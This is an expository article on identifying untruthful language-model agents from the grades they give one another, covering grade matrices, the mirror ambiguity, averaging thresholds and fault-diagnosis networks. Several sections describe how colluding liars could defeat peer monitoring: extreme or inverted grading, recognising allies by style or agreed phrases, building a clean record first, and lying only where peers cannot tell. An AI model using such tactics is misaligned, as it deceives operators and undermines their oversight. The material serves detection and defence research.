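# Detecting untruthful AI agents from the grades they give one another

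## The problem of judging truthfulness from grades alone

A language-model agent is a program built around a large language model that answers questions or carries out tasks with some independence. Developers increasingly run several agents together and have them split up a job, debate an answer or check one another's work. An agent that checks another's output gives it a grade, which is a number or a pass/fail verdict. It can be hard for an operator to tell from these grades alone which agents are truthful, because the graders are among the agents whose truthfulness is in doubt, and often nobody has the right answers to check the outputs or the grades against.

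*No-Knowledge Alarms for Misaligned LLMs-as-Judges* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) gives two reasons why the answer key can be missing. A company that automates a process with language models may have no budget for panels of human judges, or people may be supervising agents that are more capable than they are or whose work they do not understand. Relying on weak supervision instead is risky because models exploit evaluation schemes built on it, as Qiu, Carroll and Allen point out in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*. Appointing another model as judge doesn't solve the problem, because somebody then has to judge that model. Corrada-Emmanuel calls the result an infinite monitoring chain.

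Bad members can do damage in the meantime. In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) started with a pool of five fine-tuned versions of one small Qwen model and added a sixth model engineered to give wrong, misleading or unsafe responses. Across their set-ups, the sixth model lowered performance by an average of 7.12% on reasoning tasks and 7.94% on safety tasks, but the effect varied widely. Systems that blend all the models' next-word predictions barely suffered, and some debates scored higher with the bad model present. Routers, which hand each question to a single model, did worst. One router's score on a set of school mathematics problems fell from 0.738 to 0.260. With five bad models in the pool, performance on the same problems fell by 58.9%.

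Yang and colleagues also tried to remove the bad model. In the debating systems, they either let the models vote on which members looked suspicious or used an outside supervisor that scored every model's first output and disabled the lowest scorers. Across all the systems they tried to repair, supervisors restored somewhat more of the lost performance than methods without one. However, one of the supervisors was the same Qwen model that the whole pool was derived from. It had no answer key, and the experiment assumed that it acted in good faith.

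### The evaluation network and the grade matrix

The evaluation network is a directed graph with a point for each agent and an arrow from one agent to another whenever the first grades the second. The grade matrix records the grades, with a row for each grader, a column for each graded agent, and a gap wherever the network has no arrow. Here is a grade matrix for three agents, each of which has answered one question and graded the other two agents.

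| Grader | Grade for A | Grade for B | Grade for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | pass | fail |
| B | pass | – | fail |
| C | fail | fail | – |

The diagonal, where each agent would grade itself, is empty because self-grades are poor evidence. In *Agents-as-Peers* (Margalit, Avram and colleagues, 2026), twelve models answered 420 questions and each model graded all the others, which makes 132 pairs of grader and graded model and 55,440 grades. Most of the models graded their own answers higher than their peers did. On TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, peer scores had a correlation of 0.904 with the models' actual accuracy, while self-scores had a correlation of only 0.538.

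Each column shows the grades an agent received from the others, and each row shows the grades it gave them. In the matrix above, C received the worst grades and also gave the harshest. This is weaker evidence that C is lying than it appears to be.

### What a low grade can mean

A's failing grade for C could mean that C lied, that C made an honest mistake, or that C's answer was right and A graded it wrongly.

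Distinguishing lies from mistakes requires comparing the truth, what the agent believes, and what it states. Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025), in *The MASK Benchmark*, define inaccuracy as a belief that differs from the truth, and lying as a statement that differs from the belief, made with the intent that the receiver accept it. If an agent has a false belief about a yes/no question and lies about it, it will state the truth by accident, and a competent grader will pass the answer.

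In peer grading, a truthful agent is one that reports what it believes, both when it answers and when it grades, even if its beliefs are wrong. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) calls this property honesty and reserves "truthful" for answers that are actually true. An untruthful agent habitually gives false answers, false grades or both, whether from malice, faulty training, an instruction in its prompt or some other cause. An occasional honest mistake does not make an agent untruthful.

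Finding out what an agent believes takes more than grades. Ren and colleagues ask a model the same question several times in a neutral setting and compare its replies with what it says under pressure to lie. Researchers can sometimes look inside the model instead. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) concedes that honesty has no operational definition when researchers have no insight into what the model believes is true. Even a good answer key is not enough. In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) rerun a benchmark's own grading program on an agent's saved output to tell a false claim of success from a grading error. They add that a confirmed false claim does not show that the agent knew it was false.

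The difference between lying and being mistaken matters in a network, because agents that believe a lie can repeat it honestly. In *When Truth Is Distributed*, Yan, Yue and colleagues (2026) gave five agents partial views of a story in which someone repeatedly moves an object. The agents could work out its final location only by pooling what they had seen. When all five were honest, a majority of the four agents other than a designated key witness found the right location in 72.50% of runs. When the key witness lied, the figure fell to 14.17%. The false testimony kept spreading through honest agents even after the liar had left the discussion. Graders who failed every agent that repeated the falsehood would therefore fail honest agents as well as the liar.

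Graders can also be unreliable. In *The Judge is Part of the Experiment*, Guerra, Qu and Hu (2026) had language models rate answers known to be right or wrong. The judges gave right answers a high rating (4 or 5 out of 5) only 73.3% of the time when they weren't shown the correct answer, compared with 97.5% when they were. Agreement among the four open-weight judges was low, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.235, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. All four were small models, and stronger ones may well do better.

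With an error rate of this size, most of the fails an agent receives can be for correct answers. Suppose an agent answers 90 out of 100 questions correctly, and its grader fails all 10 wrong answers but also 26.7% of the correct ones. The grader then gives about 34 fails, and about 24 of them, or 70%, are for correct answers.

A wrong grade can also be deliberate. Untruthful grading is a separate fault from untruthful answering, since an agent might answer every question truthfully but mark down its rivals to improve its own rank, or give false answers but grade its peers fairly. Graders can also be untruthful without malice. In *Crowd & Prejudice*, Della Penna and Reid (2012) imagine teaching assistants who know their subject but expect a reward for agreeing with one another, so they all give higher marks to neat handwriting. Some evaluations already score answering and judging separately.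 *Beyond Static Truthfulness Benchmarks* describes a tournament based on the party game Two Truths and One Lie, with one score for how hard a model's lies are to detect and another for how well the model detects the lies of others. Both scores measure skill, and a model that detects lies well could still misreport what it finds.

In a grade matrix, how each agent answers and how it grades are both unknown, and every grade depends on how one agent answers and how another grades.

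### Estimation and identifiability

Some of this uncertainty is estimation error, which goes away with more data. If a grader passes an agent's answers with some fixed probability, the observed pass rate approaches that probability as grades accumulate, and the typical error shrinks with the square root of the number of grades. For a true pass rate of 73.3% and independent grades, the standard error is about 9 percentage points after 25 grades and about 0.9 after 2,500.

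A quantity is identifiable if the distribution of the grades fixes it uniquely, so that unlimited data would determine it. If two different states of the world produce exactly the same distribution of grades, no number of grades can distinguish them. In practice, estimation can go very well and still leave this problem unsolved. Guerra and colleagues fitted a statistical model to their judges' ratings, and it passed the usual tests of numerical convergence, but the ratings were still a weak measure of whether an answer was right.

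Margalit and colleagues concede that a group of models could agree with one another and still be wrong. The high correlation they found with accuracy is good evidence that this did not happen on the benchmarks they tried, but they needed the benchmarks' answers to show it. They also studied biased grading rather than strategic misreporting.

Della Penna and Reid turn the point into an impossibility argument about rules that sort informed from uninformed workers using only the workers' reports. In one situation, everybody is informed and reports the truth. In the other, everybody reports a shared prejudice that is unrelated to the truth on each item but has the same overall distribution as the truth. The reports look identical, so a rule that labels everyone informed in the first situation wrongly does the same in the second. A rule that labels some workers uninformed in the second situation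 wrongly does so in the first.

Friedl and colleagues prove that a related problem arises in training. Suppose a human engineer teaches an agent to label computer code as correct or faulty, and makes no mistakes while doing so. The agent may learn to report its own best judgement, or it may learn to predict what the engineer would say. Its labels would differ between these two cases only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to see. Peer graders have the same limitation, so an agent that gives false answers only where its peers cannot tell will receive the same grades as a truthful one.

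### The mirror example

The matrix for A, B and C is ambiguous in a simpler way that does not depend on subtle faults. A and B approve each other, both reject C, and C rejects both. The natural reading is that C is the liar because it disagrees with the other two.

Suppose truthful agents answer and grade correctly, while untruthful agents answer falsely, pass answers they believe are false, and fail answers they believe are true. Two opposite accounts of which agents are truthful then fit every grade.

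| Grade | If only C is untruthful | If only C is truthful |
|---|---|---|
| A and B pass each other | Both answers are right, and both graders report this | Both answers are false, and each grader turns a fail into a pass |
| A and B fail C | C's answer is false, and both graders report this | C's answer is right, and both graders turn a pass into a fail |
| C fails A and B | Both answers are right, and C turns two passes into fails | Both answers are false, and C reports this |

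The second account is the mirror solution of the first: the opposite labelling of truthful and untruthful agents, which explains the same grades equally well. The algebra is short. Let x be +1 for a truthful agent and −1 for an untruthful one, and write a pass as +1 and a fail as −1. The grade that agent i gives to agent j is then

g(i, j) = x(i) · x(j).

Changing the sign of every x leaves each product the same. Mathematicians call this a synchronization problem over a group with two elements. *Robust Group Synchronization via Cycle-Edge Message Passing* (2019) notes that such measurements sort the points into two clusters but do not determine which label belongs to which cluster.

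The two accounts remain indistinguishable even if agents make random grading errors. Suppose every agent misjudges an answer 20% of the time, independently and at the same rate whether or not it is truthful. Under both accounts, A is then expected to pass B 80% of the time and C 20% of the time. After 10,000 questions, the observed rates will typically be within half a percentage point of those values.

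The grades still narrow the possibilities. Of the eight possible labellings of three agents, the matrix rules out six, leaving only those in which A and B are of the same kind and C is of the other. How much the grades rule out depends on disagreement. If two graders contradict each other, at least one is wrong, but full agreement excludes nothing. Had A, B and C all passed one another, they could all be truthful or all be untruthful. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (Corrada-Emmanuel, 2025) starts from this asymmetry, and its alarm for faulty judges has the same limit. Using only the number of times two graders gave each of three labels on 25 comparisons, Corrada-Emmanuel could prove that at least one grader was less than 50% accurate on some label, but not which one.

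Breaking the tie requires an assumption or information from outside the grades. One option is to assume an honest majority, meaning that more than half of the agents, or of the grading weight, is truthful. With three agents, this makes C the liar. Another is to use an anchor, a piece of outside knowledge such as a checked answer or a trusted agent. *Synchronization over Z_2 and community detection in multiplex signed networks with constraints* (2015) explains that in the noise-free case, fixing the value of one point is enough to work out all the others link by link, provided that the network is connected. A third option is to assume limits on how untruthful agents behave, such as ruling out the inverted verdicts that the mirror solution requires from A and B. *A Permutation-based Model for Crowd Labeling* (2016) cites evidence that human crowd workers at worst answer at random, but a model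 trained on inverted rewards, like some of those that Yang and colleagues built, may not be as harmless.

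## Averaging peer grades in a group of language models

The simplest way to use a grade matrix is to average each column into a single score per agent and flag the agents with low scores. The operator doesn't need an answer key or an opinion about which graders are good. However, the rule needs an honest majority to exclude the mirror solution, and a bare majority is not always enough.

### The grade gap

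Suppose grades run from 0 to 1 and a share p of the agents is untruthful. Four mean grades then describe the group. Truthful graders usually recognise good answers, and untruthful graders reverse their verdicts. The figures below are invented for illustration.

| | Grade for a truthful agent | Grade for an untruthful agent |
|---|---|---|
| From a truthful grader | a = 0.8 | b = 0.4 |
| From an untruthful grader | c = 0.4 | d = 0.8 |

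In a large group, every agent gets a share 1 − p of its grades from truthful graders and a share p from untruthful ones. The expected average is therefore (1 − p)a + pc for a truthful agent and (1 − p)b + pd for an untruthful one. The grade gap is the difference between the two:

gap = (1 − p)(a − b) − p(d − c).

Here a − b is the margin by which truthful graders favour truthful agents, and d − c is the margin by which untruthful graders favour untruthful ones. If p is 0.2, truthful agents receive an average grade of 0.72 (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.4) and untruthful agents receive 0.48 (0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8), a gap of 0.24.

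Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how likely an average of independent quantities is to stray far from its expected value, gives a number of grades that is enough to detect this gap. An operator who knew the two averages would put the cut-off halfway between them, at 0.60. An agent would then be misclassified only if its average strayed by at least 0.12. With m independent grades, the chance of this is at most exp(−2m × 0.12²), which falls below 1% at about 160 grades. For ten agents, about 240 grades each are enough to keep the chance of any mistake below 1%. The number of grades needed grows with the inverse square of the gap, so half the gap requires four times as many grades.

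This calculation assumes that the graders' errors are independent, which may not be true. If ten agents all grade one another, each receives 162 grades over 18 questions. But the nine graders who read the same answer may all make the same mistake about it. In the worst case, their nine grades provide no more information than one, and the operator would need 160 questions instead of 18.

A single grade is unreliable, even from an honest grader. *Certifiable Semantic Agreement Among LLM Agents* (2026) describes a preliminary test on ten tasks in which GPT-4o, now an old model, rated how ungrounded proposals from honest and malicious agents were, on a scale from 0 to 10. Honest proposals had a median score of 2 and a 95th percentile of 5, while the medians for different groups of attacks ranged from 3 to 5.5. A threshold that wrongly flagged 5% of honest proposals caught between 10% and 50%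 of the attacks, depending on the group. The attacks did score worse on average, so an agent that attacked repeatedly would eventually stand out, but one that attacked only once probably would not.

### How many untruthful agents an average can tolerate

When untruthful graders invert their verdicts, as in the example, the gap is 0.4 × (1 − 2p). It is zero at p = 0.5, where every agent averages 0.60, and above that point truthful agents score lower than untruthful ones. At p = 0.5 the grade matrix still splits into two blocs whose members approve of one another, but averaging the columns discards this information.

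Untruthful graders may instead flatter everyone. If they give every agent full marks, c and d are both 1, so their margin d − c is zero and the gap becomes (1 − p)(a − b). Flattery shrinks the gap but cannot reverse it. The table compares the two kinds of grader, using Hoeffding's inequality and allowing a 1% chance of misplacing a given agent.

| Untruthful share p | Gap if they invert | Grades per agent | Gap if they flatter everyone | Grades per agent |
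|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.24 | 160 | 0.32 | 90 |
| 0.4 | 0.08 | 1,440 | 0.24 | 160 |
| 0.5 | 0 | no number is enough | 0.20 | 231 |
| 0.6 | −0.08 | order reversed | 0.16 | 360 |
| 0.8 | −0.24 | order reversed | 0.08 | 1,440 |

The threshold is one half only when the two margins are equal. In general the gap vanishes when p equals (a − b) / [(a − b) + (d − c)], so untruthful agents can make up for being few by grading more extremely than truthful ones. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025), which describes a system where some agents write answers and others score them, lists this behaviour as a threat, with attackers giving full marks to each other and zero to honest agents. If c = 0 and d = 1, and truthful graders still give 0.8 and 0.4, the threshold falls to 2/7, or about 29%.

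The system in that paper assumes an honest majority among both the answering and the scoring agents. An honest majority would not be enough for a plain average. Consider a group of ten agents, three of them untruthful, in which each agent grades all the others. Each truthful agent receives 0.8 from each of the six other truthful agents and 0 from each of the three untruthful ones. Each untruthful agent receives 0.4 from each of the seven truthful agents and 1 from each of the other two untruthful ones. Both sets of grades add up to 4.8, so all ten agents tie.

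Extreme grades affect the median less than the mean. If more than half of an agent's graders are truthful, the median lies within the range of the truthful grades, however extreme the others are. In the group of ten, the median is 0.8 for the truthful agents and 0.4 for the untruthful ones.

The tie also shows that small groups depart from the formula for large ones. An agent that doesn't grade itself loses one grader of its own kind, and in a group of n agents the gap becomes

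gap(n) = [n × gap − (a − d)] / (n − 1).

In the original example a and d are both 0.8, so the correction only helps. For ten agents with two inverting liars, it raises the gap from 0.24 to about 0.27. But the correction can also do harm, as in a group of two truthful agents and one liar that gives everybody zero. Each truthful agent receives 0.8 from the other and 0 from the liar, for an average of 0.4. The liar receives 0.4 from both truthful agents, so it has the same average. In a large group, the liar's zeros would lower all the averages equally and the gap would remain. In a group of three, leaving the liar's own zero out of its average is enough to hide it.

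### Noise and distortion in human peer grading

Teachers who let students mark one another's homework have met much of this before. de Alfaro, Shavlovsky and Polychronopoulos (2015), in *Incentives for Truthful Peer Grading*, split a student's grade into parts. The student looks at a submission of true quality q and forms an estimate q + ε, where ε is a random error. The student then reports

g = f(q + ε) + ξ,

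where f is a deliberate change to the grade and ξ is noise that the student adds on purpose. For an honest grader, f leaves the estimate alone and ξ is zero. A flatterer's f is a constant, so a flatterer has no need to read the submission. The inverting graders in the example fit the model as well: f(x) = 1.2 − x turns 0.8 into 0.4 and 0.4 into 0.8.

If ε and ξ average zero, averaging more grades reduces their effect, but the distortion f remains because it shifts the grades in the same direction every time.

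In the model, the grade a student gives may depend on the quality of a submission but not on whose it is. De Alfaro and colleagues defend this restriction by arguing that the software hides names and that students would be unlikely to agree to a scheme that arbitrarily gave some of them low grades. This defence is weaker for language-model agents. One attacker may control several agents, in which case none of them would object to a low grade, and an agent might recognise an ally by its style or by an agreed phrase.

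The problem observed in practice was flattery. In a university class of 83 students with 27 homework assignments, each student graded five submissions per assignment. The early homework was easy, and much of it deserved top marks. By the 13th assignment, 60% of students were giving the maximum grade to everything they reviewed. By the gap formula, that would shrink the differences between average grades to 40% of what careful grading would produce.

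The course also marked students on how closely their grades matched the consensus, so careful graders lost marks for being accurate, and some honest students joined the flatterers. The share p can therefore change when graders are rewarded for agreement. An operator who trains or selects agents for agreement with their peers could cause the same self-reinforcing shift toward flattery.

In one of the paper's remedies, the instructor grades some of the submissions and penalises students whose grades differ from the instructor's. In a large class this takes too much of the instructor's time, so a second version arranges the students in a tree with the instructor at the top. Each student grades one submission that the grader above also grades, and the student's grade is checked against that one. After the researchers built such incentives into their grading software, the share of students who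 gave only top marks dropped to less than half. They suspect that many of the remaining top marks were deserved.

### Twelve language models that graded one another

Margalit and colleagues tested simple averaging on twelve language models, as they stood in January 2026. The models came from most of the large developers and included GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and DeepSeek's chat model. Each model wrote 35 of the 420 questions, which covered facts, reasoning, current events, creative tasks and practical advice. Every model then answered every question in at most 200 words. For questions on current events, all the models received results from the same search service.

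The models then graded every answer from 1 to 10, with instructions to put correctness ahead of eloquence. They did this three times: once with names hidden and answers in random order, once with names visible and the order random, and once with names hidden and the order fixed. The main ranking uses the first set of grades and leaves out self-grades. An agent's score is the plain average of its peers' grades.

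To check the averages against known answers, the researchers ran the same grading on two benchmarks. The correlation between peer scores and accuracy was 0.904 on 264 questions from TruthfulQA and 0.873 on 611 problems from GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The rank correlations were 0.881 and 0.763, respectively. Most of the models did very well on GSM8K, which leaves little variation to explain. Self-scores, which were compared only on TruthfulQA, had a correlation of 0.538 with accuracy.

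These correlations are based on twelve data points. A standard 95% interval runs from about 0.69 to 0.97 for the peer scores on TruthfulQA, and from about −0.05 to 0.85 for the self-scores. Peer averages followed accuracy closely, but it is less certain how much better they are than self-scores. Both benchmarks are also old and public, and Margalit and colleagues acknowledge that familiarity with the questions may have made the graders look better than they are.

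Agreement was weaker on the questions that the models wrote themselves. One of the researchers rated a sample of answers by hand, and across 540 of them the ratings had a correlation of 0.520 with the mean peer grade. Some of the drop is expected because this comparison uses single answers rather than averages over hundreds, and because about 90% of the hand ratings were 7 or higher.

The hand ratings also suggest that peers would struggle to catch a liar on questions about current events. Of the 57 answers that scored below 7, 34 had wrong or incomplete information about current events, and 11 of those accepted a false premise about a conference. The graders had no web access and did not see the search results behind the answers, so they had little to check such claims against.

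None of the twelve models in the study was deliberately made untruthful. The study is good evidence that average peer grades identify the models that are more often right when all the graders are trying to grade well. It does not measure how truthful models grade deliberate falsehoods, or how untruthful models grade others.

### Errors that average out and errors that do not

An error averages out if each new grade draws it independently and the draws have a mean of zero. An error that persists across questions because of the graded agent or its particular graders is a bias, and asking more questions measures it more precisely without removing it. Margalit and colleagues measured several effects, some of which can either average out or be biases, depending on the design of the evaluation.

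The order of the answers is the clearest case of bias. With a fixed order, the model in the first slot scored 0.39 points higher than with a random order. The largest drop for any other slot was 0.16 points. Each slot in the fixed order always held the same model, so part of the difference may come from the model rather than its position. Shuffling the order for each question spreads any advantage of position over all the models, which turns the bias into noise. On a scale from 0 to 1, 0.39 points is about 0.04. This is small compared with the gap of 0.24 in the worked example, but it equals the gap that would remain if 45% of the agents were inverting liars.

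Showing graders the models' names raised some models' scores and lowered others'. This is a bias because a model's reputation carries over from question to question. Hiding names helps, though graders may still recognise a model from its style. Self-grading is also a bias, but several models graded themselves about the same as their peers did, or lower. Dropping the diagonal of the matrix removes each model's grade for itself, but a model can still improve its rank by marking down its rivals.

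The researchers also checked whether models did better on questions they had written themselves. The average advantage was only 0.039 points, but Gemini 3 Pro scored 0.41 points higher on its own questions and Grok 4.1 Fast scored 0.47 lower. These differences have little effect on the ranking when each model contributes the same number of questions, but they would matter if one agent could set most of them.

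Severity is the tendency to grade harshly. When every model grades all the others, a harsh grader lowers the others' averages by the same amount, so their ranking relative to one another doesn't change. But the harsh grader gains a little on them, as the liar did in the group of three. In a group of twelve, a model that grades one point more harshly than the rest lowers every score except its own by 1/11 of a point, or about 0.09.

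Harsher graders tended to rank higher in the study, with a correlation of −0.685 between a model's generosity and its peer score. This is partly because models don't grade themselves. A harsh grader's severity doesn't lower its own score, and a strong model gives lower grades on average because it never grades its own good answers. To see whether severity distorted the ranking, the researchers rescaled each grader's marks to a common average and spread, and separately fitted a statistical model with an offset for each grader. No language model moved by more than two places in the first check or one place in the second, and the top five stayed the same.

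Harsh grading would distort scores more in a sparse network, where each agent has few graders. An agent with only two graders, both harsh, will score low however many questions it answers. Assigning graders at random and changing them often turns this bias into noise too.

None of these remedies removes errors that several graders share. The twelve models' grades had an average pairwise correlation of 0.609, which could mean that the models all recognised good answers or that they all had the same preferences.

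### Pass/fail grades and finer scales

Ranking agents without an answer key can be harder with grades on a ten-point scale than with pass-or-fail grades, even though the scale seems to carry more information. In *Judging LLMs on a Simplex*, Vossler, Xia and colleagues (2025) asked when the true ranking of a set of models is identifiable from the grades that language-model judges give them. They assume unlimited data, so there is no sampling error.

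With two levels, the argument is short. Suppose a judge passes a share r of right answers and a share w of wrong ones. A model that answers a share π of questions correctly then has a pass rate of

w + (r − w)π.

If r is greater than w, and both are the same for every model, a higher pass rate always means higher accuracy. The pass rates therefore determine the models' ranking but not their accuracies. For example, pass rates of 70% and 60% could come from accuracies of about 71% and 57% if the judge passes 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones, or from accuracies of 40% and 20% if it passes every right answer and half of the wrong ones.

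The condition that r exceeds w rules out the reversed ranking, as an honest majority rules out the mirror solution.

The other condition, which Vossler and colleagues call constancy, is that the judge's error rates do not depend on whose answer it reads. They also prove a version for groups where judges may be biased towards themselves, as in peer grading. It requires at least two judges that treat all the other models alike, and at least four models to rank. Four are needed so that two judges that are themselves being ranked have two other models in common. If those two models differ in accuracy, they fix the conversion between the two judges' scales, just as two known temperatures fix the conversion between Celsius and Fahrenheit. The judges themselves can then be ranked too.

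With three or more levels, these assumptions no longer determine the ranking. In an invented example, a judge sorts 100 answers from each of two models, X and Y, into wrong, partly right and right. A partly right answer earns half a point.

| | Wrong | Partly right | Right | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X, as the judge graded it | 40 | 40 | 20 | 40 |
| Y, as the judge graded it | 50 | 10 | 40 | 45 |
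| X, if the judge calls half of all partly right answers wrong | 0 | 80 | 20 | 60 |
| Y, if the judge calls half of all partly right answers wrong | 40 | 20 | 40 | 50 |

Y is better if the judge makes no errors, but X is better if the judge is too hard on partly right answers. The grades are exactly the same in both cases, and the judge treats both models alike in each, so more data cannot show which model is better.

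The theorem shows that some sets of models have no identifiable ranking, but others can still be ranked. When one model gets mostly top grades and another mostly bottom ones, their order is the same under every plausible account of the judge. The ten-point grades of Margalit and colleagues probably followed accuracy so well partly because the models differed enough and the graders were good enough.

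Converting a fine scale into passes and fails does not always ensure constancy either. If "fail" covers both absurd answers and nearly right ones, a judge will mistakenly pass the nearly right ones more often. A model whose wrong answers are mostly nearly right then has a higher w than the others.

Vossler and colleagues also compared simple averaging with a Bayesian method, which starts from a range of plausible error rates for each judge and carries that uncertainty through to the ranking. For three of the benchmarks, 19 models answered the questions and two deliberately weak judges, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini, graded them. On GPQA, a set of hard science questions, averaging the two judges' grades gave a rank correlation of 0.720 with the true ranking, against 0.818 for the Bayesian method with self-grading removed. On MMLU-Pro, a broader test, the simple average did slightly better,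 with 0.834 against 0.822.

The methods differed more in their error bars. On GPQA, the bootstrap, a common method that accounts only for sampling error, gave 95% intervals that contained the true rank 72% of the time. The Bayesian intervals contained it 85% of the time. On Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems with three grade levels, the figures were only 54% and 56%. Coverage reached 90% only when the researchers allowed the judges' treatment of different models to vary widely. An operator who ranks models by averaging grades on a finer scale may therefore be far too confident in the ranking.

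### Judges whose errors depend on the agent

It is reasonable to assume that graders pass wrong answers at a roughly constant rate when all the models are trying to answer well. The assumption is much less reasonable when some models are untruthful, because an untruthful agent may write its false answers to be convincing, and graders will then pass more of them than they would honest mistakes. Suppose truthful graders pass 90% of right answers, 20% of honest mistakes and 60% of convincing falsehoods. A truthful agent that is right 70% of the time has a pass rate of 69%. An untruthful agent that is right only 40% of the time has a pass rate of 72%, so averaging the grades ranks it higher.

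*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about agents that carry out long tasks. A judge's error rates can depend on the record of actions it reads, so in general an operator cannot measure them on one agent and apply them to another. The paper proposes checking a random sample of each agent's work and, where the judge's accuracy on that agent is unknown, reporting a set of possible ranks instead of a single order. This random check is an anchor, and it requires human effort for every agent.

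A literature search up to December 2026 found no theorem that gives the conditions under which averaged grades separate truthful from untruthful language-model agents. The grade-gap formula gives a condition, but it takes the four mean grades as given, and a liar can change three of them by adapting its answers or its grading. The nearest result is in *Being Corrupt Requires Being Clever, But Detecting Corruption Doesn’t* (Jin, Mossel and Ramnarayan, 2018), which studies a network where each member is either truthful or corrupt and reports on all its neighbours to a central agency. In that network, truthful members make no mistakes, which cannot be guaranteed for any language model, and the agency uses the individual reports rather than averages.

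## Mutual testing when liars may report anything

Averaging grades works only if untruthful agents don't grade too extremely. Computer engineers in the 1960s studied a version of the problem without this restriction. In their model a faulty unit can report anything, but a sound unit never makes a mistake. An operator can then often identify the faulty units with certainty, and can check in advance whether a given network makes this possible.

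### Units that test one another

Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, wanted large computers to find their own broken parts. They expected the next generation of machines to consist of single chips powerful enough to test other chips. In their model, each test ends in a pass or a fail. The result is correct if the tester is sound, but a faulty tester can give either result, whatever the state of the unit it tests. They call the full set of results the syndrome.

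For language-model agents, "faulty" means untruthful, and the syndrome is a matrix of grades, each of which is one agent's verdict on whether another is truthful. Under this fault model, untruthful agents may invert their verdicts, flatter other agents or give extreme grades. They may also coordinate, give their own allies failing grades, or grade accurately for a while to build a good record.

The operator has to assume some limit t on the number of faulty units, because if every unit were faulty, they could produce any syndrome.

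### Telling two explanations apart

Suppose the operator has two candidate sets of faulty units. The syndrome is certain to rule out at least one set only if some unit outside both tests a unit that belongs to exactly one of them. Wang, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *The g-good-neighbor diagnosability of product networks under the PMC model*, credit this condition to a 1984 paper by Dahbura and Masson.

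If F1 and F2 are two possible sets of faulty units, a tester outside both is sound whichever set is the right one, so its report is correct. When it tests a unit that belongs to only one of the sets, its report shows which set is faulty. If there is no such test, the faulty units can make the results fit both sets. Units that belong only to F1 report as if F2 were the faulty set, and units that belong only to F2 report as if F1 were. Every result is then the same in both cases.

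The mirror example with agents A, B and C fails this condition. The two candidate sets of liars, {C} and {A, B}, include all three agents, so there is no agent outside them whose grades could show which set is correct. Only the assumption that there is at most one liar rules out {A, B}.

### How many agents and how many graders

Preparata and colleagues derived two requirements for finding every faulty unit whenever there are at most t of them.

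- **The system needs at least 2t + 1 units.** With fewer, the operator could split the units into two camps of at most t each. If each camp passes its own members and fails the other camp, either one could be the faulty one.
- **At least t other units must test each unit.** If a unit has fewer than t testers, all of them could be faulty, and the limit would still allow one more fault. No reliable report would then show whether the unit itself is faulty.

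These requirements are not always sufficient. *Characterization of Connection Assignment of Diagnosable Systems* (Hakimi and Amin, 1974) proves that they are sufficient if no two units test each other, and gives the exact conditions for the general case.

Mutual testing can make it impossible to tell which agent is lying. Suppose there are five agents, A to E, and at most two are liars. A, D and E all test one another. B and C test each other, and A tests both of them. Every agent has two testers, so the network meets both requirements. But if A is a liar and B and C fail each other, the second liar could be either B or C, and their only other tester is A, whose grades can't be trusted.

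Having every unit test every other solves this, because 2t + 1 units are then always enough to identify up to t faulty ones. The sound units all pass one another, and any loop of units in which each passes the next must be entirely sound or entirely faulty. A loop of more than t units must therefore be sound, so its members' reports on all other units are reliable. An operator could find up to five liars among the twelve models that Margalit and colleagues studied if the truthful models never made a mistake.

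### A star and a circle

In a star network, the central hub and each leaf test each other, but leaves don't test other leaves. An operator gets this network by letting one supervisor check its workers and each worker check the supervisor.

Suppose a hub has four leaves and at most one of these five agents is a liar. If the hub is the liar, all four leaves fail it, and they can't all be lying. If a leaf is the liar, the other three leaves pass the hub, so the hub is truthful and its report identifies the lying leaf.

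With up to two liars, this no longer works. The leaves can still expose a lying hub, but only the hub tests the leaves. Suppose the hub fails every leaf and every leaf fails the hub. The hub may be the only liar, or any one leaf may be lying too. Jin and colleagues point out that two liars in a star of five or more agents, however large, can stop an operator from identifying even one truthful agent.

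The same number of agents, five, can do better if they are arranged in a circle and each tests the next two. Preparata and colleagues proved that this design, among others, can find up to two faults. In the following example, agents 1 and 2 are the liars.

| Grader | Grade for the next agent | Grade for the one after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2: fail | 3: fail |
| 2 | 3: fail | 4: fail |
| 3 | 4: pass | 5: pass |
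| 4 | 5: pass | 1: fail |
| 5 | 1: fail | 2: fail |

The operator can start from the passes. Agent 3 passes agent 4, which passes agent 5. If 5 were a liar, 4 would be one too for passing it, and so would 3 for passing 4. Three liars would exceed the limit, so 5 is truthful. Agent 5 fails 1 and 2, so they are the two liars.

If the liars are not next to each other, the other three agents pass one another in a loop. For example, if 1 and 3 are the liars, 2 passes 4, 4 passes 5, and 5 passes 2. These three can't all be liars, so all three are truthful. Every pair of liars in the circle fits one of these two patterns.

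If each of five agents tests only the next one, the operator can always identify a single liar, but not always both liars when there are two. For instance, if agent 1 lies, there is no reliable report on agent 2. However, Preparata and colleagues showed that the operator can identify at least one faulty unit, replace it and test again. With 14 units and up to 6 faults, finding all the faults at once takes at least 84 tests per round, while one of their designs for step-by-step repair uses 24. The saving depends on having sound replacements, and a new copy of the same language model may be no more truthful than the old one.

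Other researchers have relaxed the requirement of t testers by restricting where faults can occur. Ding, Li and colleagues (2026) describe one version in *The cyclic diagnosability of Cayley graphs generated by transposition triangle-free unicyclic graphs*. It assumes that the faulty units never include all of a unit's neighbours. This assumption is reasonable for chips that break at random, but liars who can choose their positions may surround an agent on purpose.

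### Classifying almost all agents in a sparse network

Finding every liar in a large group takes many grades. If up to 4,000 of 10,000 agents may be untruthful, each agent needs at least 4,000 graders, for a total of at least 40 million grades. *Distributed Corruption Detection in Networks* (Alon, Mossel and Pemantle, 2020) showed that far fewer grades are enough if the operator accepts leaving a small share of the agents unclassified.

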